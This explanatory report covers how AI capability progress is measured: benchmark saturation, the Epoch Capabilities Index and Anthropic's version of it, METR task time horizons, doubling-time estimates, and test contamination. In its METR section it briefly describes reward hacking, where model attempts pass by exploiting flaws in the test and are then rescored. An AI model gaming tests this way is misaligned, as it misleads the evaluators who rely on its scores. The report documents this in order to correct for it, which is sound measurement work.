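# Measuring whether AI capabilities are still improving, and how long a capability stays profitable

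## What a capability curve is and what it means for one to flatten or decay

A capability curve plots AI models' benchmark scores against their release dates. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare the new models that developers release every few months. Most curves show only the frontier, the best score any model has achieved by a given date.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from genetics to international law, is a typical example. Guessing scores 25%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the scores of successive OpenAI models: 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025.

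A capability curve's level is the score, its slope is how fast the score changes, and its curvature is whether the slope is rising or falling. A curve strengthens when its slope is positive and growing, flattens when its slope is positive but shrinking, and decays when its slope is negative. MMLU's curve flattened after 2023, when its slope fell from about 14 points a year to about 2. A frontier curve tracks the highest score so far, so it cannot decay.

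When people say that an AI capability has decayed, they mean that a deployed model performs worse than it did, that a test no longer distinguishes the best models from one another, or that a capability has lost its market price.

### Worse service, worn-out tests and lower prices

A well-documented case of a deployed model getting worse involves Anthropic's Claude models. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its quality had dropped. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and that an AMD executive had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

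Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the reported problems to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, to shorten waits. It reversed this on April 7. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Engineers fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, they added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, and they removed it four days later.

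Programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API saw no change. A researcher who benchmarked the models that way would have found nothing wrong, and Anthropic's own tests at first failed to reproduce the complaints.

A test can also stop being useful because it is saturated, as MMLU is. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. Lee points out that differences within so narrow a range could be noise. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not near that limit, they call it stagnation, and a new method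 may separate the models again.

The saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. A value near 1 means the gap is too small to distinguish from noise. On this index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

The "nearly half" count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error. They replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate. If the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.82 with the square root, which counts as high saturation, but practically zero with the full 10,000. When they checked this choice across all 60 benchmarks, the ranking held up well (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, so the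 ranking is more reliable than the count.

If a test is sound, saturation may also mean that models have mastered the task. Either way, researchers need a new test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years.

A capability can stay at the same level and still sell for less each year as more suppliers offer it. Benchmark scores won't show this decline because they don't measure price.

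### Equal steps in ability, unequal steps in score

A ceiling distorts a curve well before any model reaches it. The usual way to describe the distortion is the logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

Here *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the test, both in the same arbitrary unit. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Suppose ability starts two units below the difficulty and rises by one unit every six months.

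| Month | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | |
| 6 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 12 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 18 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 24 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 30 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

An observer would report at month 12 that progress was speeding up and at month 30 that it was running out, even though ability followed the same trend throughout.

The distortion can be reversed if the formula is right. Taking ln(score / (1 − score)) turns the scores back into −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, which form a straight line again. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, uses the same function. But the logistic link between ability and score is an assumption, and other S-shaped links would space the steps differently.

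### The choice of axis

One way to avoid the 100% ceiling is to measure task length, which has no maximum. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Anyone plotting time horizons still has to choose a scale for the axis.

If four models released at equal intervals have time horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 10 hours, the gains are 2, 3 and 4 hours, so a plot in hours bends up and shows acceleration. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same models show a slowdown, because the horizon grows by a factor of 3, then 2, then about 1.7. If *h* is the time horizon, the curvature of log *h* is *h*″/*h* − (*h*′/*h*)². Whenever growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential, the plot of *h* bends up and the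 plot of log *h* bends down.

METR's figures, as Lee gives them, run from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last step added 9 hours, about three times the gain from all the earlier steps combined. It amounts to two doublings in six months, compared with a little over three in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1. The series speeds up whether it is measured in hours or in doublings, but much more in hours.

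The choice of axis also affects how much each model influences a fitted curve. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of hours and found steady exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the hours themselves and found that growth had already passed its inflection point, on June 6, 2025. Their method minimises squared error in hours, so a 30% miss on a three-hour model counts about 2,000 times as much as a 30% miss on a four-minute model, and the last few points largely determine the fit. On a log scale, the two misses count equally. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues say the comparison is not fair.

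Equal steps along the logarithmic axis can add different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and finds that difficulty barely rises as the time a human needs goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

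### Whether general capability has a unit at all

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no right axis for capability. Saying that progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, such as Celsius, on which every unit represents the same amount. Saying "twice as capable" requires a scale that also has a true zero, like Kelvin rather than Celsius.

A benchmark score is linked to the thing tested, which is linked in turn to what people actually care about. Loose links preserve the order of scores, so someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. But the size of a difference carries over only if both links are almost lawlike, so it doesn't follow that the first person is 50% better. Lewis thinks a combined index has the same problem, because the spacing of its scale depends on an assumed link function. Lewis also objects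 to taking hours at face value, because that would make the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI disagrees with Lewis about units. It describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It is hard to see how anyone could check this without an independent measure of impressiveness, so Lewis seems to have the stronger argument.

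Some findings do not depend on how the capability axis is scaled, so Lewis's phrase "a counsel of despair" overstates the problem. Stretching or squeezing the axis while preserving order cannot change whether the frontier is rising, which of two models is ahead, or the date on which the record passes a stated mark, such as an eight-hour task. A sudden break also remains visible, because a slope that doubles overnight on one axis doubles on any smooth relabelling of that axis. Gradual curvature, however, can change with the scale, which undermines most claims that AI in general is gently speeding up or slowing down. Such claims still make sense about a named quantity, such as hours or their logarithm.

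Even a sudden change in a curve's slope can come from the measure rather than the models. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has climbed 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering) came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Time horizons also began growing faster in 2024. Lewis suspects that both measures may share an artefact, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that progress sped up.

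### Single and stacked S-curves

The logistic function can also describe how a quantity grows over time, if it grows faster as it gets larger until a limit slows it. This use is easy to confuse with the link between ability and score. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write it as *y*′ = *k*(1 − *y*/*L*)*y*, where *k* is the growth rate and *L* the ceiling. While *y* is small, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential (*y*′ ≈ *ky*). The proportional growth rate is still 99% of *k* at 1% of the ceiling, and 90% at 10%. The slope doesn't begin to shrink until *y* reaches half the ceiling, the turning point.

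Early data therefore determine *k* but provide very little information about *L*. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves in which the bracket stays at exactly 1 until *y* reaches half the ceiling. Below that point, curves with quite different ceilings are identical, so even unlimited, perfect data could not distinguish them. With noisy data, forecasters tend to place the turning point too close to the present. Oil is the standard example. In 1956 Hubbert expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production rose.

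The turning point of June 2025 looks like another instance. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, shows that the next model released overshot the fitted curve, which Ge and colleagues had offered as a plausible alternative and not as a firm forecast. The post's default rule is that anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If the trend began in 2019, it was seven years old at the time of the post, and the rule gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years. This result depends on the starting date. If the trend began with the first reasoning models, it was less than two years old, and the rule gives a better than even chance that it ends within two years.

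A single method can also flatten while the frontier keeps advancing. The airspeed record passed from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, each of which improved until it neared its own limit. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. If logistic curves that each rise by one unit have midpoints two time units apart, their sum follows almost a straight line, with a slope between 0.499 and 0.501, for as long as new curves keep arriving. Adding on a logarithmic axis means multiplying on an ordinary one, so a series of methods that each multiply capability by the same factor looks like one smooth exponential.

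Ge and colleagues prove a related result for a fixed number of S-curves multiplied together. With *k* curves, the product at first grows like e^*kt*. The growth rate falls by roughly one unit as each curve passes its turning point, and the product levels off after the last one. Progress from a fixed stock of methods therefore slows in stages, and steady growth needs new methods. They split METR's data into two components and place the turning point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's series ended in May 2026, so it cannot be used to test the later date.

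### Still rising, and still paying

Whether the frontier is still rising depends on the best model at each date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

Whether an existing capability is still profitable depends on buyers, rivals and the cost of serving it. A two-year-old model can do everything it did at release and still lose money on every request. If frontier models are improving quickly, its customers may switch to them, or may be content with something cheaper that does the job. If progress at the frontier stalls, that may protect the model's seller, or give competitors time to catch up and undercut it. We can't predict which of these will happen from the slope of the capability curve alone.

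## Combining benchmarks into one capability scale

Models took about fourteen months to saturate Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems. Its hardest problems would take a specialist days. On launch day in July 2025, the best model scored 6.25%, according to Manifold's prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had saturated the tier with a score of 97.6%. By the end of that month, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100%, according to LLM Reference, which cites Epoch AI's data.

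Fixes to the test may account for a little of that rise, since earlier models may have lost points on faulty questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, of which two are public. GPT-6 Astra therefore solved 40 of the 41 private problems, and the fixes can't explain most of a climb from 3 problems to 40. Because models get close to the maximum score this quickly, a capability curve that covers more than a year or two has to combine several tests.

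### The formula and its parameters

Examiners face the same problem when students take different tests. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of answers. The two estimates depend on each other, since a question is rated as hard if able students miss it, and a student is rated as able for getting hard questions right.

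Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Their formula is the logistic link between ability and score, with a slope *α* added for each benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, which is the same number on every benchmark, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes *D*. A benchmark whose tasks are about equally hard has a steep slope, because models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a small range of *C*.

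Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and the same rise takes about 13 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 more sharply, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A least-squares routine then adjusted them all together to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit did not use release dates or training compute, so the upward trend in the results is not built into the method.

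The scores alone don't determine a zero point or a unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on the first scale equals roughly 24 ECI points.

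### Linking models that share no benchmark

Suppose an old model (Old) took only an easy test, a new model (New) took only a hard one, and a third model (Bridge) took both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Bridge | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not taken | 73% | 4 |

If both slopes are 1 and the easy test's difficulty is 0, a model's capability minus a test's difficulty equals ln(score / (1 − score)). Old scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability is 0. Bridge scored 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scored 27% on the hard test, which puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. New scored 73% on the hard test, which puts it 1 unit above the test's difficulty, at 4. The formula also gives estimates for the missing scores. Old would score 5% on the hard test, and New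 would score 98% on the easy one.

Without Bridge, the distance between the two tests would be undetermined. New would still be one unit above the hard test and Old would still be level with the easy one, but New could be ten units ahead of Old or ten behind.

Linking the tests through only one model is also fragile. If leaked questions had raised Bridge's score on the easy test from 88% to 95%, New's lead over Old would have grown from 4 units to nearly 5, even though Old's and New's answers hadn't changed. The example also assumed that the hard test's slope was 1. With a slope of 2, the hard test's difficulty would be 2.5 and New's capability 3, and those values reproduce all four scores equally well. The scores can't determine the slope because, even with the easy test's slope and difficulty fixed, there are five unknowns and only four scores.

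More overlap removes this freedom and averages out the errors. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer benchmark scores. When they relaxed this rule, most capability estimates barely changed, but more models got implausible ones. Epoch AI now uses a stricter rule for the ECI, requiring at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Even ten scores of 99% would not clearly place a model on the scale.

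### Fit and uncertainty

The single number predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues found an average *R*² of 0.81, meaning the formula explained 81% of the variation in scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the average was 0.71. The typical error was about 10 percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 but large compared with the gaps among current rivals. The ten best models in their study were within about 0.2 units of one another on the capability scale.

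Epoch AI has since switched the ECI to a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best value. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the change was made to better justify the uncertainty estimates. The published ECI is the average of the plausible values, with a 90% interval around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

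Intervals published before the change show that uncertainty can grow towards the top of the scale. Epoch AI put o1 at 142.7, with an interval of 140.9 to 143.7. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, which is more than twice as wide and extends further above the score than below it.

The uncertainty widens because the S-curve flattens near a benchmark's ceiling, so the same noise in the score corresponds to a wider range of capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a blog post with a toy version of the calculation, estimates that a 50% score on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95% implies 176 ± 4. The curve's steepness is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score, so it is 5.3 times as steep at 50% as at 95%, which accounts for the whole difference in uncertainty. The Bayesian ECI assumes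 that noise shrinks near the ceiling, which limits the loss of precision to about 2.3-fold.

A frontier model's ECI therefore depends mostly on the few benchmarks it hasn't mastered. GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 result alone would put its ECI above 176. Its other results lower the estimate, and Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives its actual ECI as 166.

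No finite capability predicts a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters perfect scores as 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% taken by itself would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it 22 points above. Scores on other benchmarks reduce the effect of this choice, but Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that it still matters, and it will matter more as models saturate more tests.

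The remedy is to keep adding harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 additions to its collection in July, seven of which are used in the ECI. But new benchmarks also introduce error, because a test's difficulty is hard to estimate when nearly every model fails it. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates difficulty in such cases.

Epoch AI also refits the whole table as results arrive, so a model's ECI can change without anyone retesting it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That score can safely be called 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's only if both come from the same fit.

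### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic used Epoch AI's public code and added its own benchmarks to make the AECI. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from the public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI and ECI values are not comparable. For example, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 159.2 AECI, but this score can't be used to rank it against GPT-6 Astra, which has an ECI of 166.

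The first published AECI also used the wrong version of a model as an anchor. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's blog post, points out that Anthropic had set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, while Epoch AI uses the weaker June version. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the 20 points between the two anchors covered a smaller difference in capability. On Ho's figures, that would inflate every difference between scores and every yearly gain by about 24%. The ratio between two slopes would not change, so the error would not affect a claim that the speed of progress had doubled. Anthropic corrected the anchor when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

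With that release, Anthropic compared its recent models with a straight line through the scores of its own frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 AECI points above the line, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecasting blog post, described Mythos Preview's jump as a possible sign of a faster trend.

A model can be well ahead of Anthropic's trend line and still be on trend on the ECI, because Anthropic's line includes only its own models, while the ECI frontier includes every company's. A Claude model that caught up with a rival would be ahead of Anthropic's trend but not the industry's.

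Which model ranks higher also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude score above their general ECI on software engineering and below it on math. In Jaeho Lee's figures, Claude Fable 5.1 has a general ECI of 164 and a software ECI of 167. GPT-6 Astra has 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, so it leads Fable overall but trails it on software.

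A model might score 162 on software and 156 on mathematics when the trend predicts 158 on either index. An index that was five-sixths software and one-sixth mathematics would put it at 161, three points above trend, while one that was only one-third software would put it at 158, on trend. Neither real index is a simple average, but giving software more weight would also raise a Claude model's score relative to the trend. Anthropic's added benchmarks are proprietary, so outsiders can't check how much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from the mix of benchmarks.

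### Whether ten points always mean the same

Ho and colleagues' own checks lend some support to Lewis's objection that the spacing of such a scale depends on an assumed formula. When they replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fitted about equally well (an *R*² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). But the two shapes space high scores differently. On the S-curve, going from 88% to 95% takes about as much added capability as going from 50% to 73%, whereas on the straight line it takes less than a third as much as that larger step.

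This is less of a problem than it could be, because the S-curve is nearly straight in the middle and most models score in that range on several benchmarks. Frontier models have the fewest such benchmarks, so the spacing on the scale is least reliable at the frontier, which is the part people most want to measure.

Intuition is an unreliable check on these estimates. Ho and colleagues estimate the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, though many users found the later step less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, and they warn that their data on early models are thin. Either factor could explain the mismatch, and the users' impression could also be correct.

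The best evidence for the scale's spacing is its fit with METR's time horizon, which is measured outside the index. Capability on Ho's scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an *R*² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Equal steps on the scale therefore match roughly equal numbers of doublings, which is reassuring if a doubling of task length is the unit one cares about. Epoch AI cautions that other quantities of interest need not be linear in ECI points.

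### Training towards the tests, and leaked answers

Developers can train for the benchmarks they know will appear in the press. Ho and colleagues tried to measure how much this raises capability estimates. They counted a benchmark as targeted if at least one leading developer had published a score on it, then estimated each model's capability separately from 9 targeted and 10 untargeted benchmarks, all created since 2024. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the targeted set, equal to between two and three months of progress at their estimated pace of 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

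This reply is not strong evidence, because with 19 benchmarks the test could easily miss a modest effect. The test also can't detect developers training for mathematics or coding in general, since that would raise targeted and untargeted scores together. Whether such training counts as cheating is debatable, because a model that really has become better at mathematics has gained a capability, though perhaps not a general one.

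Selective reporting is easier to deal with. Epoch AI runs many of the tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, which publish bad results as well as good ones. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far those models are behind the frontier.

Contamination, where test questions or answers get into the training data, varies a great deal from test to test. GPT-5.4 Pro's results on FrontierMath show no sign of it, even though OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI reported that the model solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 withheld from OpenAI. The difference isn't statistically significant, and a leak would be expected to produce the opposite pattern.

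GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from flaws dated June to August 2026. The score fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the new flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Anthropic ran its own contamination checks on Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 6*, a summary of that part of the model's system card, reports that gains on the coding benchmark SWE-bench remained after strict filtering for memorised answers, but that Anthropic left out the benchmark MMMU-Pro because it could not resolve doubts about contamination.

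Combining benchmarks partly protects against leaked test questions. If a leak helps every model about equally, the fit mostly lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty rather than raising the models' estimated capabilities. But if the leak helps newer models more, as one would expect once questions have been online for years, the effect looks like progress.

### The weight on mathematics and code

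Ho and colleagues concede that their benchmarks probably favor mathematics and reasoning. To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, they dropped random subsets of them 100 times. The yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the runs, so the trend doesn't depend on any single benchmark. But dropping benchmarks at random can't correct a bias across the whole set, because a random part of a mathematics-heavy set is usually mathematics-heavy too.

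Averaging whole benchmarks also makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary. MMLU has about 16,000 questions but counts as one score in the fit. Splitting it into two halves of equal difficulty would nearly double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same. Fitting individual questions, as item response theory normally does, would avoid this, but many benchmark results are available only as totals.

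A single capability score misses some models' particular strengths and weaknesses, which appear as errors in the fit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Burnham that found two main dimensions in nearly the same data. One was general ability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

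To address this, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and lets users build their own. This helps with subjects that have many benchmarks, but does little for ordinary office work, which has few. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

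## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can finish

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in hours of human work. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so the horizon reflects how hard the work is, not how long a model can run unattended.

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. A set of a thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

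### From human timings to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates. The professionals start without background knowledge of the project, so "two hours" means two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

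METR then gives the model six attempts at each of the same tasks. A scaffold, software that connects the model to tools, manages the attempts. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the test, which is called reward hacking, and rescore them.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. The curve can be written as:

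success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The success rate is 50% when *t* equals *h* and 80% when (*t*/*h*)^*b* equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*).

For example, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about 5.5 times the second, so *b* is about 0.81. METR's two figures determine the rest of the curve.

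| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 24 hours | 13% |

On the same curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

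The curve gives average success rates, and individual tasks can be far from the average. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to how difficult it will be for a model.

### How fast the horizon doubles

In March 2025, METR reported that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time now depends heavily on which years the fit includes.

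| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

All these windows end in November 2025. The 2019 figure for Time Horizon 1.1 still relies on old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 196 days and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, so a forecast is of little use unless it includes the window it is based on.

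A shorter window contains fewer models, so its estimate is noisier. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, concluded that progress was somewhat, but not dramatically, faster than before. With the revised tasks and three more months of releases, the speed-up looked much larger.

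Some of the change came from the revised tasks alone. On the original tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. On the revised tasks, they had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 4.7 doublings to 5.9, which shortened the doubling time from about 188 days to 148. METR also switched testing software, but that made little difference. On the revised tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

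METR considers the revised set an improvement because it removed tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. It also acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing which tasks to add, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time may have contributed too. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the revised tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had a horizon of about an hour. Frontier models therefore crossed most of the flat stretch early in the window with the shortest doubling time. A small gain in ability would have produced several doublings within that stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's horizons, which account for the uneven spacing, predicted results outside the fitted data better than METR's did.

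### How errors in human timings affect the trend

METR calculates its published intervals as if each task's human time were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons, allowing for uncertainty in those times. The intervals became 14% wider, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The trend is robust because a uniform error in task times doesn't affect it. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is twice as long, but the time it takes horizons to double stays the same. The horizons are much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR times only the people who succeed, and those who fail might have needed much longer, so taking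 failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%.

An error that grows with task length would change the measured doubling time. METR may have recruited stronger people for harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. Guessed times could be too long or too short. If METR's estimates for long tasks were twice the true times, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would be about 6 hours, while GPT-4's would still be a few minutes. The average doubling time between the two models would be about 158 days instead of 138. The trend would still be fast because the measured increase is about two-hundredfold.

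### Running out of long tasks

The intervals around METR's estimates widened sharply in 2026. The figures below are 50% horizons on the revised tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
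| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

To find the task length at which a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Even so, the revision made the estimates for models released in 2025 more precise. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

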